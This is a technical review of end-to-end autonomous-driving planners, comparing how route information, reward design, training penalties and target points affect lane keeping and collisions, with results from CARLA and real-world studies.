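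Before the adaptation, a policy trained in Boston reached its goal in 42 per cent of the Singapore test scenes. It left the road and failed in 36 per cent of them, even though its input included Singapore's exact lanes and road edges. After the adaptation, it reached its goal in about 92 per cent of all the test scenes and left the road and failed in about 1 per cent. The form of the input was the same in both cases, but the adapted policy had practised on Singapore's narrower lanes and different junctions.

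The difference in driving side caused some of the failures. In one scene, a policy trained in Singapore, where people drive on the left, kept left in Boston and hit an oncoming car head-on. But when Wang and colleagues mirrored the Boston map to make its traffic drive on the left too, the success rate rose only from 36.7 to 38.2 per cent, so most of the difficulty must have come from something else.

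The adapted policy still failed when a car started somewhere the map didn't cover, such as a parking lot or an access road. The paper calls its behaviour there "erratic or undefined". In the illustrated example, the car first headed for the road, then turned left and drove off it again.

The car had its goal the whole time, but the goal in this scene was also off the road, so the car could only reach it by doing something that training had penalised. The adaptation started its cars on the mapped lanes, so the policy had little or no practice with a blank map. For both reasons, this failure doesn't quite prove that a goal position can't replace road structure. Wang and colleagues say such failures are infrequent but don't give a count.

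### An unmarked street in 2026

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) tested a real car on a street without lines, using a network modelled on NVIDIA's from 2016. The street is 450 metres long, with two-way traffic, pavements, three curves and no junctions. Parked cars stand partly in the right-hand lane. The car drove at 20 km/h. The network received only a camera image, which was enough because there was no choice of route.

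The study compared the original network with a version fine-tuned on copies of the training images that had artificial blur, rain, glare and other disturbances. Each version drove the street three times in each condition.

| Condition | Runs completed, original | Runs completed, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet ground | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
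| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the four difficult conditions, the original network completed 1 run of 12 and the fine-tuned one completed all 12, a difference too large to be due to chance. The street had no lines in any of the runs, so missing lines alone can't explain the failures. The original network could drive with a clear view of the remaining cues, but it failed when water, dirt or glare obscured them. More varied training images fixed this without any route information.

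The main reservation is that both networks had trained on this street. Training took place in autumn and testing in winter, with different parked cars, so the networks couldn't simply repeat a memorised path. They could still have relied on features unique to the street, as PilotNet probably did with the banners in Las Vegas.

Lambertenghi and colleagues also distorted the live camera image while the original network drove a shorter part of the street, apparently with one run for each setting. The car finished when the image was fully greyscale but crashed when the colours were strongly falsified, which suggests that the network didn't need colour but could be confused by wrong colours. The car also finished with dotted lines or zigzags drawn across the image. This isn't surprising, because the network was trained on a street without lines. A network trained on marked roads might react differently.

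A second system drove the same street with laser scanners, a lane-level map and satellite positioning accurate to about 2 centimetres, so it could locate its lane without painted markings. When the researchers distorted its laser data, most failures were collisions, while the camera network often steered too sharply or not sharply enough. The map showed where the road went, but the system still had to detect the parked cars with its sensors.

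### What companies have published

Companies have driven far more than 450 metres, but their figures are harder to apply to unmarked roads. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) comes from comma.ai, which makes openpilot, a driver-assistance system that people install in their own cars. The paper includes usage data from 500 drivers over about two months. These data are evidence that the system works well enough for people to use, but they don't measure how well it keeps its lane on roads without markings.

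Its lane-keeping tests took place in a simulator. A network trained only on recorded drives passed 5 of 24 lane-centring tests, while two networks also trained on the results of their own steering passed all 24. Learning to return to the lane centre evidently made a large difference, as it did for the Berkeley planner, but these were general tests of lane centring.

In closed-loop tests on reconstructed real scenes, the openpilot variant in *Lao Siji* scored 0.96 out of 1 for following lanes in towns and 0.72 for left turns. The scenes are grouped by manoeuvre, so the scores don't isolate the effect of missing lane markings. Junctions often have no lane lines through the middle, which might contribute to the lower score for turns, but turns also involve sharper steering and crossing traffic. Additional closed-loop training reduced the number of turn scenes that ended off the road from 14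 to 6.

Wayve, a British company, has reported drives in 500 cities. Wang and colleagues cite this as evidence that large driving models can transfer to new cities that resemble their training data, but say that cities with very different traffic still need new recordings. The evidence is Wayve's account of its own system, and the claim is about new cities rather than unmarked roads.

### Mine roads and snow

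Haul roads in open-pit mines have weak lane structure and irregular layouts. *UnsDrive* (2026) compares several planners on recorded mine driving, and the existing ones made larger path errors and collided more often than on city benchmarks. The new planner, also called UnsDrive, reached a driving score of 84.25 in closed-loop tests on a mining benchmark. Comparing this with the much lower scores of around 50 on Bench2Drive means little, because the roads and traffic are so different.

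Snow can cover the lines, the kerb and the edge of the asphalt at once. Bojarski and colleagues show PilotNet on a snowy New Jersey road in 2018 and say that it did a "credible job", which is a judgement, not a measurement. In *Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges* (2025), lane-keeping controllers trained by reinforcement learning drove on simulated slippery roads, some with no visible markings. Two controllers designed for robustness stayed closer to the lane centre than a standard one. The paper concludes from their smooth steering and throttle commands that they could run on real hardware without further processing, but smooth commands in a simulator are weak evidence that a car would hold its lane on real snow.

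Other researchers look for cues that remain visible. *SnowyLane* (2025) detects the posts along rural roads and uses them to fit a smooth curve for the lane. The paper provides 80,000 synthetic images for training and testing, and its method performed better than ordinary lane detectors under heavy snow. The paper tests only perception, so it doesn't show whether a car could steer by the posts.

Yang and Bos (2026), in *Tracking the Invisible*, detect the wheel tracks that earlier traffic left in snow. Packed snow in a track gives off more heat radiation than loose snow, so they combined a colour camera with a thermal one. They made training labels by driving their own car in existing tracks and projecting its recorded path onto the images. Their network found 21 per cent of the track pixels with the colour camera alone, 55 per cent with the thermal camera alone and 76 per cent with both.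 The data set has only 951 original images, and again no car was steered using the network's output.

Wheel tracks can also lead a car to the wrong side of the road. In one example, the colour-only network mainly found the tracks in the opposite lane, which were easier to see. A route line from an ordinary map usually runs along the middle of the road, so it wouldn't reliably help the car choose between the two pairs of tracks. An HD map would show the correct side, but Yang and Bos point out that traffic in snow makes new paths, so people may no longer be driving in the mapped lane.

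## How planners are taught to avoid fences and kerbs

The Berkeley planner's designers said it crashed into the fence of a small roundabout because imitation alone had given it no concept of collision. The obvious remedy is to penalize crashes during training, but this helps only if the training includes bad situations and the network's input shows what to avoid.

### Penalties for overlap

Bansal and colleagues added such penalties to the training of ChauffeurNet in 2018. For each of ten moments over the next two seconds, their network predicts how likely the car is to cover each pixel of its top-down picture. Two of the penalties compare this prediction with a mask of forbidden pixels:

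penalty = (1 / WH) · Σ B(x, y) · M(x, y)

B is the predicted probability that the car will cover the pixel at (x, y), and W and H are the width and height of the picture in pixels. M is 1 where the car must not be and 0 everywhere else. It marks other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in the collision penalty, and everything that isn't road in the road penalty.

Suppose the network predicts that the car will cover 200 pixels, each with a probability of 0.9, and 30 of them lie beyond the kerb. The probabilities for those 30 pixels add up to 30 × 0.9 = 27. Dividing by the 160,000 pixels in ChauffeurNet's 400-by-400 picture gives a penalty of about 0.00017. If all 200 pixels are on the road, the penalty is zero.

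The collision penalty covers only moving road users, so a path through a roadside fence would not trigger it. But the fence would usually stand on forbidden pixels of the road mask, so the path would still be penalised. ChauffeurNet's input also includes the kerbs, which gives the network information that it needs to avoid this penalty and that the Berkeley planner lacked. However, the road-mask penalty has no safety margin, so a path that passes a hand's width from the kerb incurs practically no penalty.

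These penalties have almost no effect when the network trains on recordings of good human driving. Once its predictions are close to the human's path, they no longer overlap with anything forbidden, and the penalties stay at zero for the rest of the training. The artificially displaced examples, which also teach recovery, help to prevent this. Bansal and colleagues deliberately kept displaced paths that ran off the road or into other vehicles, so that the penalties would not all be zero.

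Those examples create a conflict, because the imitation part of the training still rewards the network for copying the path, including the crash. Bansal and colleagues therefore switched off the imitation part for a random half of the examples. They kept a separate penalty for any part of the predicted car that fell outside a car-wide strip along the target path, so the network still learned the path's shape from that half.

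### What the penalties achieved

Bansal and colleagues compared five versions of the planner in closed-loop simulation, with 20 scenarios for each situation. All five did well at stop signs, red lights and plain lane following. Their results differed when the car had to pass a vehicle parked on the right shoulder, or return to its lane after starting off-centre and at an angle on the approach to a bend.

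| Training | Hit the parked vehicle | Returned to the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | about half | none |
| Displaced examples added | about half | about half |
| Penalties added as well | about half | about half |
| Same, with imitation at half weight | about half | all |
| Same, with imitation off in half the examples | 10% | all |

The penalties made no clear difference in either test until the researchers also weakened the imitation. That fits the conflict described above, in which the network was learning to copy some of the paths that the penalties discouraged. The drop in collisions with the parked vehicle, from about ten to two, is probably real, although the 20 scenarios came from only four locations, each tested at five starting speeds.

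The version trained only by imitation never got back to its lane, even though its input showed the route throughout. It failed because, like the Berkeley planner, it had no training in returning to the route.

There is less evidence for fences and kerbs. The comparison adds all the penalties in one step, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty for leaving the road, and none of the reported situations includes a roundabout or a fence. In a further test with a slow car ahead, the version with the best results in the table twice tried to squeeze past and grazed the left edge of the road, so the penalty evidently didn't stop it from touching the edge.

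Bansal and colleagues also list U-turns and cul-de-sacs among the situations that ChauffeurNet couldn't handle without more training data, and some of the turns it planned were too wide. If the small roundabout in the Berkeley study was the turning circle of a cul-de-sac, ChauffeurNet might well have failed there too.

### The Berkeley follow-up

ChauffeurNet's penalties apply to predicted paths in recorded scenes. In their follow-up study, Chen and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, at the central roundabout of a CARLA town. The car had to enter, pass two exits, leave at the next one and reach a goal point. At every step it received the sum of five terms:

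- its speed, or 10 minus its speed once it drives faster than 5
- −10 for a collision with another vehicle
- −1 if it is more than 2 metres from the route
- a penalty that grows with the square of the steering angle
- a constant −0.1, to discourage standing still

None of these terms covers fences, so the follow-up never tested the remedy the group had proposed after the fence crash, a penalty for hitting any obstacle. The closest substitute is the penalty for straying from the route, which applies only once the car is 2 metres off the lane centre. If the lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 1.9 metres, the car then reaches 1.2 metres beyond the edge of the lane. It would hit a fence closer than that before the penalty applied.

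The penalty is also small. A car driving straight at a speed of 5 earns 4.9 per step on its route and 3.9 when it is too far from the route, while a stationary car earns −0.1. The reward therefore favours driving outside the lane over stopping. Chen and colleagues tried a penalty that increased with distance from the route, but the fixed one worked better.

They tested three learning algorithms in dense traffic, with 50 trials each. The best one, soft actor-critic, entered the roundabout in 86 per cent of trials, left it at the correct exit in 64 per cent and reached the goal in 58 per cent. The other two entered about as often but never reached the goal. The group's imitation planner had succeeded far more often in what was probably the same roundabout, although the start and goal may have differed.

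Almost all the failures were collisions with the vehicle ahead. Chen and colleagues blame the input picture, which shows a vehicle's speed only as a trail of fading boxes. Another network compresses this picture to 64 numbers before the driving policy receives it, and pictures reconstructed from those numbers had lost much of the fading. The reward did penalise these collisions, ten times as heavily as leaving the route, but they kept happening because the policy had too little information to avoid them.

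### A reward that ends with the crash

Setting the size of each penalty by hand is difficult, and policies can learn to earn reward in unintended ways. Roach, an earlier planner trained by reinforcement learning in CARLA, received a reward for matching a desired speed. At a red light the desired speed was zero, so standing still earned a high reward without risk. Early in training, the policy sometimes waited at green lights until they turned red.

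Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, replaced this kind of reward with a simpler one:

r = RC · Πp − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes in the current step. Each p is a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the reward when the car commits a minor infraction, such as speeding. A major infraction, such as a collision, ends the drive. T also subtracts one point for a collision or a red-light violation.

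The whole route is worth 100 points. A car that crashes after 40 per cent of it keeps at most 40 points, minus a 1-point penalty, and loses the chance to earn the other 60. Nobody has to decide how large the crash penalty should be relative to a metre of progress, since most of the loss comes from missing the rest of the route. The policy also gains nothing by waiting at a green light.

CaRL reached a driving score of 64 on longest6 v2, a set of 36 CARLA routes, compared with 22 for Roach, and it hit other vehicles about a seventh as often. The new reward accounts for only part of the improvement. In training runs of ordinary length, with the best batch size for each reward, the new one scored 38 and Roach's 34, a gap smaller than the variation between Roach's training runs. But when Jaeger and colleagues increased the batch size, training with Roach's reward broke down, while results with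 the new one improved. This allowed them to train on 300 million steps instead of 10 million, which raised the score from 31 to 64 in a separate comparison.

CaRL's input has a channel for static objects, which the 2019 Berkeley input image lacked. Jaeger and colleagues report that it mostly failed by missing motorway exits or by being hit from behind when another car ran a red light. They don't include driving into fixed obstacles among its main failures, but their main results list collisions with pedestrians and vehicles, not with fences or kerbs. They tested CaRL in the towns where it had trained, so its results aren't evidence of how it handles unfamiliar kerbs.

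### Steering by the drawn route

The picture given to CaRL's driving policy originally showed the road surface, the lane markings and the complete route, drawn lane by lane. The reward allowed the car to leave the planned lane, for instance to avoid traffic, but the policy followed that lane almost all the time. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that it had learned to ignore the road and the markings and steer by the route alone.

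The Berkeley planner did the opposite in the lane with the yellow line on its right, where it followed the markings rather than the route. A policy that steers by the route should cope well with missing paint, as long as the route runs through the correct lane and nothing blocks it. CaRL's route changed lanes at fixed places regardless of traffic, and the policy changed lanes there too, which led to crashes on highways.

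Jaeger and colleagues then drew the route only inside junctions. The policy learned to choose its own lane elsewhere, but it now sometimes took the wrong turn. In their comparison, route completion fell from 94 to 63 per cent and the driving score from 41 to 31, while the rate of vehicle collisions fell by about a third. The two versions also differed in the extent and detail of their pictures, so the change in the route doesn't account for all of the difference in results. Longer training recovered much of the lost route completion, but the original route line had still both kept the car on course and led it into other cars.

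### Learning where the road is

CaRL receives the road layout from the simulator, but a camera-based planner has to work it out. *PLOP* (Buhet, Wirbel and colleagues, 2020) gives its network an extra task to help it do this. PLOP was developed at the car-parts supplier Valeo and predicts paths from a front camera, laser scans and past positions. Its only route information is a command: follow, left, straight or right.

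During training, the network also had to label each pixel of the camera image as road, pavement, lane marking, vehicle, pedestrian, traffic sign or signal, or none of these. Driving and labelling use the same image-processing layers, so those layers have to retain information about where the road ends. The network doesn't use the labels to drive, so the part that produces them can be removed after training. Because road and pavement are separate classes, labelling teaches the network roughly where the kerb is, but there is no class for fences.

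In a closed-loop simulation based on 13 kilometres of recorded driving, Buhet and colleagues counted a lateral error whenever the car strayed more than a metre from the human driver's path.

| Lateral errors | With the labelling task | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| City streets, 8 km | 0 | 4 |
| Test track, 5 km | 4 | 7 |

Without the labelling task, the errors seemed to occur in hard turns and at the roundabout. One would expect this if the network represented the road layout less accurately, since a car on a gentle curve can stay in its lane for a while by continuing as before. The turn commands were the same in both versions, so route information can't explain the difference.

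The numbers are small, however. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 11 would occur by chance about 12 per cent of the time. The remark about turns and roundabouts is based on a map of where the errors occurred, not on a count for each type of road. The labelling task also cut the cases in which the car drove too fast from 98 to 47, but one braking manoeuvre can produce several of these errors, so the drop is weaker evidence than it appears.

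An offline test would not have shown the effect. On recorded scenes, PLOP's best predicted path had an average error of 0.79 metres with the labelling task and 0.77 metres without it.

Buhet and colleagues also tested a small network that used only past positions as input. It made hundreds of lateral errors overall but kept its lane in the test track's large roundabout, where a car already turning at the right rate only has to keep turning. Staying in lane in a large roundabout is therefore weak evidence that a planner can recognise the roundabout's shape. Small roundabouts and the entries and exits of large ones are harder tests because the curvature changes quickly.

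Few papers report results for roundabouts separately. Chen and colleagues give success rates for each exit of one roundabout, but CaRL's scores average over routes of one to two kilometres, so a planner could do badly at roundabouts without the scores showing it.

### Swerving because of the cones

In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) moved obstacles to check whether a planner that drives around them in tests has learned where it can and can't go. Their planner, also called PlanT 2.0, receives each nearby object as a box with a position, size and speed, along with a coarse picture of the road and lane lines and a route line of 20 points one metre apart. It learned by imitating PDM-Lite, a rule-based program with access to the simulator's internal information.

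It is a strong planner by the usual measures. It scored 92.4 on Bench2Drive and 74.7 on longest6 v2, where CaRL scored 64 and the program the planner had imitated scored 73. Because its input is a list of objects, the researchers could change one object without altering the rest of the scene and see how the planned path changed.

They started with a construction site in the car's own lane, which the planner normally drives around. When they moved the site to the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as if its own lane were blocked. It also changed its path when the site was to the right of its lane. Then they put the site back in the lane and removed only the cones, leaving the warning sign in place. The planner's path went straight ahead.

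The planner swerved when cones were in the scene, wherever they stood, even if the lane was clear. Without cones it drove on, even though the sign still blocked the way. If it had worked out its path from the space available, it would have driven on in the first case and swerved in the second. Because the two errors were in opposite directions, the presence of cones explains them better than general caution or carelessness, neither of which can account for both.

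Construction sites were the only source of static objects in the network's input, and CARLA's sites look much alike. A network that swerves whenever cones appear would therefore do as well in training as one that measures the gap. It would also do as well on a benchmark with the same kinds of construction site, so a planner with this flaw can score 92.4.

Gerstenecker and colleagues illustrate each of these changes with one example and don't report how often the planner reacted wrongly. The examples show that it can respond to the wrong thing, but not that it never uses an obstacle's position. They found a similar problem when they moved the car closer to a construction site. The planner didn't make its lane change steeper, so its path went through the obstacle. It had apparently memorised the expert's lane changes, which varied very little.

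The planner also used the car's heading as a cue that the road was clear. In the recordings, the expert passed an obstacle only when the oncoming lane was clear, so the road was always clear when the car was turned. When the researchers rotated the car by about 10 to 15 degrees in four scenes with oncoming traffic, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed.

Some collisions happen because PDM-Lite passes very close to obstacles, so a planner that copies it with a small error scrapes them, most often by returning to its lane too early. Gerstenecker and colleagues recommend that PDM-Lite leave more room and that the training data include more varied obstacles and manoeuvres, but they didn't train a new version to test this. The recordings also contain no crashes, and after a collision the planner often kept accelerating and hit something else.

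### A fence outside the input

PlanT 2.0 has the same problem with fences as the Berkeley planner. In one type of scenario, oncoming vehicles cut slightly into the car's lane on a bend, and the car has to move over. On some rural roads, a fence on the right limits how far it can move. PDM-Lite takes the fence into account, but PlanT 2.0's input doesn't include it, and PlanT 2.0 repeatedly collided with such fences.

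The route line couldn't have prevented these crashes. It showed the planner where its lane was, but the planner had to move away from the centre of that lane by the right amount, and for that it would have needed the position of the fence. Adding the fence as an input is hard because the computation this type of network needs grows with the square of the number of objects, and a long fence would take many boxes. The road picture is too coarse to help. Each pixel covers 50 centimetres, so the 80 centimetres that a car typically has to spare on each side are less than two pixels wide.

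The picture also barely changed the benchmark score. PlanT 2.0 scored 92.4 on Bench2Drive with it and 93.3 without it, a difference well within the variation between training runs. A planner can therefore score high on this benchmark with little information about the road layout beyond the route. Gerstenecker and colleagues kept the picture anyway, because they doubt that a planner could handle realistic traffic without one.

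Changing the planner's output reduced collisions with fixed surroundings more clearly. Many planners predict where the car will be at regular time intervals, but when the car is standing still, those points are all in the same place and don't show how to steer. PlanT 2.0 separately predicts a path of evenly spaced points and uses it for steering. On CARLA's long validation routes, this lowered the rate of collisions with fixed surroundings from 0.27 to 0.14, and a variant that predicted speed differently reached 0.10. The planner still had no fences in its input, so the improvement probably came from following the intended path more accurately.

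## Route points that keep the car in its lane and sometimes pull it out

CaRL and PlanT 2.0 received a line of closely spaced route points. Planners that steer from camera images in CARLA usually get only one target point at a time, yet by 2023 several were driving most of the way along routes more than a kilometre long. This was puzzling, because they had learned by imitation from fixed recordings, without the artificial drifting that ChauffeurNet and the Berkeley planner had needed. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) traced much of this ability to the target points.

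### The same network with commands or points

The researchers used TransFuser, a network that combines a camera image with laser scans to predict the car's path. One version received turn commands and another received target points. The points lay in the lane centre, about 30 metres apart on average and never more than 50. A third received turn commands and also trained on artificial drift. The researchers randomly changed a second camera's position and angle at every step and adjusted the recorded path to match each shifted view.

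Jaeger and colleagues trained each version three times and tested each trained network three times on 16 routes in two towns withheld from the training data. The ± figures give the standard deviation across the three training runs.

| Route information | Artificial drift | Driving score | Route completed (%) | Route deviations per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn commands | no | 32 ± 8 | 56 ± 12 | 0.86 |
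| Turn commands | yes | 35 ± 3 | 54 ± 4 | 0.99 |
| Target points | no | 39 ± 9 | 84 ± 7 | 0.00 |

With target points, the network completed 28 percentage points more of its routes. If target points made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time, which is reasonable evidence from only three training runs with them and three without. The 7-point gap in driving score is within the spread between training runs. A car that gets further also has more chances to commit infractions, each of which lowers the score.

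A car can drive in the oncoming lane and still have a zero in the last column, because a route deviation is a wrong turn or a departure of more than 30 metres. The target-point network with that zero hit fixed objects such as poles 1.04 times per kilometre. In CARLA these stand only outside the lanes, so the car must have left its lane regularly and then returned.

Some of the benefit may also have come from knowing where to turn, since the count doesn't separate wrong turns from drifting. The experiment changed the route information but not the road markings, and nobody repeated it with the lines removed, so it only shows what a lane-centre point adds on CARLA's ordinary roads.

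Less controlled comparisons between different planners show the same pattern. On a benchmark of 36 routes, the best publicly available planner using turn commands completed 48 per cent of the distance and deviated 0.88 times per kilometre. Seven planners using target points completed between 70 and 94 per cent, with at most 0.08 deviations per kilometre. One of them, LAV, first plans a path from a command, then refines it using the target point as an additional input. LAV's developers found that this refinement raised route completion by 50 points, which Jaeger and colleagues attribute mainly to the target point.

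### How a point corrects steering errors

When Jaeger and colleagues forced the car out of its lane, TransFuser and LAV planned paths towards the nearest target point. The expert always drives through these points in the training recordings, so a network can match the expert fairly well by aiming at the next one.

This shortcut is often useful. Suppose a car on a straight road has a constant heading error of one degree and 80 centimetres to spare on each side. It drifts 52 centimetres over 30 metres and would reach the line after 46 metres. If it steers back to a point in the lane centre every 30 metres, it corrects the drift before reaching the line, even though the network still makes the steering error.

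The pull towards the points explains how these planners could recover without being trained to. It also means they depend on a lane-level map, even though they receive no HD map as input. Each target point gives them a small part of such a map, because placing the point requires knowing where the lane centre is.

On a road without paint, such a point would still mark the lane if it were in the right place and the car knew its own position. A point from an ordinary map would usually lie on the yellow line, 1.75 metres from the centre of a 3.5-metre lane, and would pull the car there. Jaeger and colleagues list this dependence on accurate maps and positioning as a limitation of their study, because real points may not be as accurate as CARLA's.

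### A point beyond a bend

When the next point lies beyond a bend, aiming straight at it takes the car out of its lane. Take a two-lane road in a country that drives on the right, with a 90-degree bend to the left. The centre of the car's lane follows a circle with a radius R of 15 metres, and the yellow line is 1.75 metres further in. As with the checkpoints that led over a kerb, a straight path between two points on the curve cuts inside it. If the car and its target point are a distance L apart along the lane, the gap is at most

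s = R · (1 − cos(L / 2R))

where the angle is in radians. The car in this example is again 1.9 metres wide.

| Distance to the point along the lane | Largest distance from the lane centre | Position of the car |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0.2 m | inside its lane |
| 10 m | 0.8 m | left side at the yellow line |
| 15 m | 1.8 m | centre on the yellow line |
| 23.6 m | 4.4 m | across the oncoming lane, up to its far edge |

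The last row covers the whole bend, with the car at its start and the target point at its end. The bend is 23.6 metres long, short enough to fit between two target points at the average spacing. On a right-hand bend, the same shortcut would take the car over the inside kerb. A more accurate map wouldn't help, because each of these target points is already exactly in the lane centre.

This is the worst case, because a real network usually combines the point with what it perceives. But Jaeger and colleagues show two planners, TransFuser and the camera-only TCP, making this kind of mistake at night in one of the test towns. Both planned paths that tilted towards the point instead of following the street, and drove into the opposing lane. The paper gives these as examples, without a count of how often they happened.

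### An accurate picture of the road that had little effect

TransFuser had detected the bend when it planned a path across it, so poor perception doesn't explain the mistake. The network is also trained to label the road and its markings in a top-down picture, much as PLOP labels its camera image. In the scene where the car cut the turn, this picture was quite accurate.

Jaeger and colleagues suspect a step near the end of the network called average pooling. TransFuser represents the surroundings as a grid of 8 by 8 cells, each with a list of numbers that describe what is there. Before planning the path, it averages each number over all 64 cells. If one number is 1 for road and 0 for anything else, and 16 cells contain road, the average is 0.25 whether the road bends left or right. Real features are richer and may retain some hints about position, so pooling makes the road's shape hard to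 recover but doesn't necessarily erase it. The target point enters after this step with its coordinates intact, so the network can use it more easily.

They replaced the pooling with a transformer decoder, which keeps the 64 cells separate and labels each with its position. When the decoder plans the path, it computes a weight for every cell and takes a weighted sum, so the cells that contain the bend can count for much more than the rest. Finally, they added shifted and rotated training views like those they had tried with the turn commands.

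| Final stage | Shifted views | Driving score | Route completed (%) | Collisions with fixed objects per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling | no | 39 ± 9 | 84 ± 7 | 1.04 |
| Transformer decoder | no | 43 ± 6 | 93 ± 3 | 0.55 |
| Transformer decoder | yes | 49 ± 8 | 90 ± 4 | 0.10 |

All three versions received the same target points, yet collisions with fixed objects fell by about 90 per cent. The decoder halved them, and the shifted views then cut them to less than a fifth of what remained. The paper gives no spread for the collisions, but a drop of this size is unlikely to be noise. A lane-centre point every 30 metres was therefore enough to keep the car on its route, but to stay in the lane between points, the car also needed to make better use of the road picture and practise recovering from small errors.

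The shifted views did not improve route completion in the version with commands, but this doesn't show that practice helps only when the network also has target points. That version may have kept its lane better and still taken wrong turns. Jaeger and colleagues don't report its collisions with fixed objects, which might show whether its lane keeping improved.

The finished planner, TransFuser++, also had more training data, a separate pretraining stage and a path output that didn't depend on speed. In the two test towns it completed 99 per cent of its routes and hit fixed objects 0.01 times per kilometre. But it drove at less than 35 km/h. The lanes in these tests also contained no static obstacles, so a target point could never lead the car straight into one.

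### The bias in a stronger network

Newer CARLA tests do put obstacles in the lane. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) set out to improve TransFuser++ for these tests. TransFuser++ had strong scene features and a decoder that kept the positions of the grid cells, but it still steered too readily towards the target point. Weak scene features, the usual explanation for this bias, therefore could not be the whole explanation.

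The researchers first changed the program that the network imitates, so that its decisions relied less on things the network's sensors couldn't detect. Driving improved, but two failures still stood out, even in clear weather with little traffic.

In one of them, the planned path failed completely when the target point was far away or in an unusual place, such as behind the car in a roundabout. This can easily happen. A car that enters an American roundabout from the south and leaves to the west first has to turn right, towards the east, which puts a point on the western road behind it. Driving directly to the point would take the car against the traffic.

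The other failure occurred when the point was in the next lane. The car steered hard towards it and disregarded traffic and obstacles in between. It did the same when the point was inside an obstacle. CARLA's route does not account for obstacles, so the car should drive around such a point.

Nguyen and colleagues blame the stage at which the target point enters the network. TransFuser++ first passes the scene through six decoder layers, which produce a description of each point on the path. A small recurrent unit, whose starting state comes from the target point, then turns each description in order into a step and adds up the steps to form the path. The unit's memory holds only 64 numbers, while the decoder works with 256, so there is little room to weigh the target point against the scene.

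*Addressing the Fundamental Barriers towards End-to-End Driving in Simulation* (Nguyen, 2025), a master's thesis on the same project, describes the resulting link between the target point and the path as almost linear. When the point moves to one side, the path moves with it. The network predicts the car's speed separately, without using the target point, so a car that is off its route can turn sharply towards the point at a speed that doesn't suit the turn.

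The 2023 repair improved the information that reached this last stage but kept the recurrent unit. The new planner, TransFuser v6, removes that unit. It scales the target point to a fixed range and feeds it into the decoder alongside the scene features, so all six layers can combine the two.

### From one point to three

A single point also gives little information about the shape of the route. A point two metres ahead doesn't show whether the road then bends, and a point in the next lane doesn't show whether the car should stay there or only pass an obstacle. Adding a second point did not help in an earlier test. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024), TransFuser++ had a driving score of 82 with the next two target points, compared with 85 with one, and it completed 96 per cent of its routes instead of 99. The paper reports no spread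 for the version with two points, so it may not really have been worse.

TransFuser v6 gained nothing from extra points at first either. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues write in the *Supplementary Material for LEAD* that this was because the software counted a target point as visited, and moved on to the next, once the car came within 7.5 metres. In most training frames, the point after the current one was therefore so far ahead that it added almost nothing. They reduced the radius to 3 metres in training, so the car more often had one point just ahead and the following one close enough to show where the route went next. In testing, 5 metres worked best.

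This change gave the planner three route points: the one it had just passed, the current one and the next. On a bend, these points form an angle, which shows that the route turns but not how the lane curves between them.

The next table shows both changes on two benchmarks. Bench2Drive routes are about 150 metres long, and Longest6 v2 routes are about 2 kilometres long. The figures are averages over three trained networks.

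| Planner | Driving score, Longest6 v2 | Driving score, Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent unit, one point | 34.05 ± 1.50 | 84.94 ± 0.50 |
| No recurrent unit, one point | 40.70 ± 2.86 | 87.26 ± 0.47 |
| No recurrent unit, three points | 42.13 ± 0.75 | 89.29 ± 0.45 |

Removing the recurrent unit clearly helped on both benchmarks. According to Nguyen and colleagues, most of the improvement came from the routes where distant or oddly placed points had broken the planned path. But the researchers also rescaled the target point in the same step and, according to Nguyen's thesis, gave the network the speed and the turn command separately instead of as one combined input. The experiment therefore supports the explanation about the recurrent unit but does not isolate the unit's effect.

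The two extra route points helped on Bench2Drive. On Longest6 v2, the score was 1.4 points higher with them, but that gain is smaller than the spread in scores between the networks, and other measurements give even less evidence of an improvement.

The turn command also complicates comparisons of point spacing. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues point out that it always belongs to the same place on the route as the target point, so moving the points further apart can make the command arrive earlier. A planner that uses both the points and the command may react to either change.

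### A weaker pull back to the route

If a network steers less strongly towards its target points, it should also be worse at returning to them after an error. Nguyen reports the incident counts behind the scores, and they show this effect.

| Incidents, Longest6 v2 / Bench2Drive | Recurrent unit, one point | No unit, one point | No unit, three points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with fixed surroundings | 48 / 46 | 14 / 21 | 3 / 15 |
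| Driving outside the route's lanes | 35 / 45 | 20 / 13 | 22 / 11 |
| Collisions with vehicles | 95 / 134 | 120 / 121 | 77 / 91 |
| Route deviations | 14 / 5 | 34 / 37 | 60 / 22 |

Without the recurrent unit, the car drove 23 per cent further on Longest6 v2 and still hit fixed surroundings far less often. But its route deviations more than doubled on that benchmark and rose from 5 to 37 on Bench2Drive. Nguyen and colleagues explain that once the car is off the route, the planner no longer pulls it back towards the target points. In the thesis, Nguyen calls this a trade-off between unbiased navigation and the ability to recover.

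Deviations on Longest6 v2 are serious because each one ends the drive. The benchmark has only 36 routes, so a count of 60 deviations must cover all three networks trained for each version, or 108 drives per version. The car left the route in 14 of those drives with the recurrent unit, 34 without it and 60 with three route points. Average route completion was 63, 77 and 63 per cent respectively.

The driving score still rose slightly in the last step because the car had fewer collisions. The shorter driving distance explains only part of that drop, since collisions with fixed surroundings fell from 14 to 3 while the distance fell by less than a fifth. Using three points seems to have made the car safer while it was on the route but, on these long routes, more likely to leave it.

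It isn't clear why the extra points led to more deviations on Longest6 v2 and fewer on Bench2Drive. Nguyen watched recordings of the drives and suspects badly tuned steering control and too little training data for some scenarios and for Town06. A weaker pull alone can't explain the difference, since it would have raised the number of deviations on both benchmarks. The long routes also require more lane changes, so the car has more chances to miss one.

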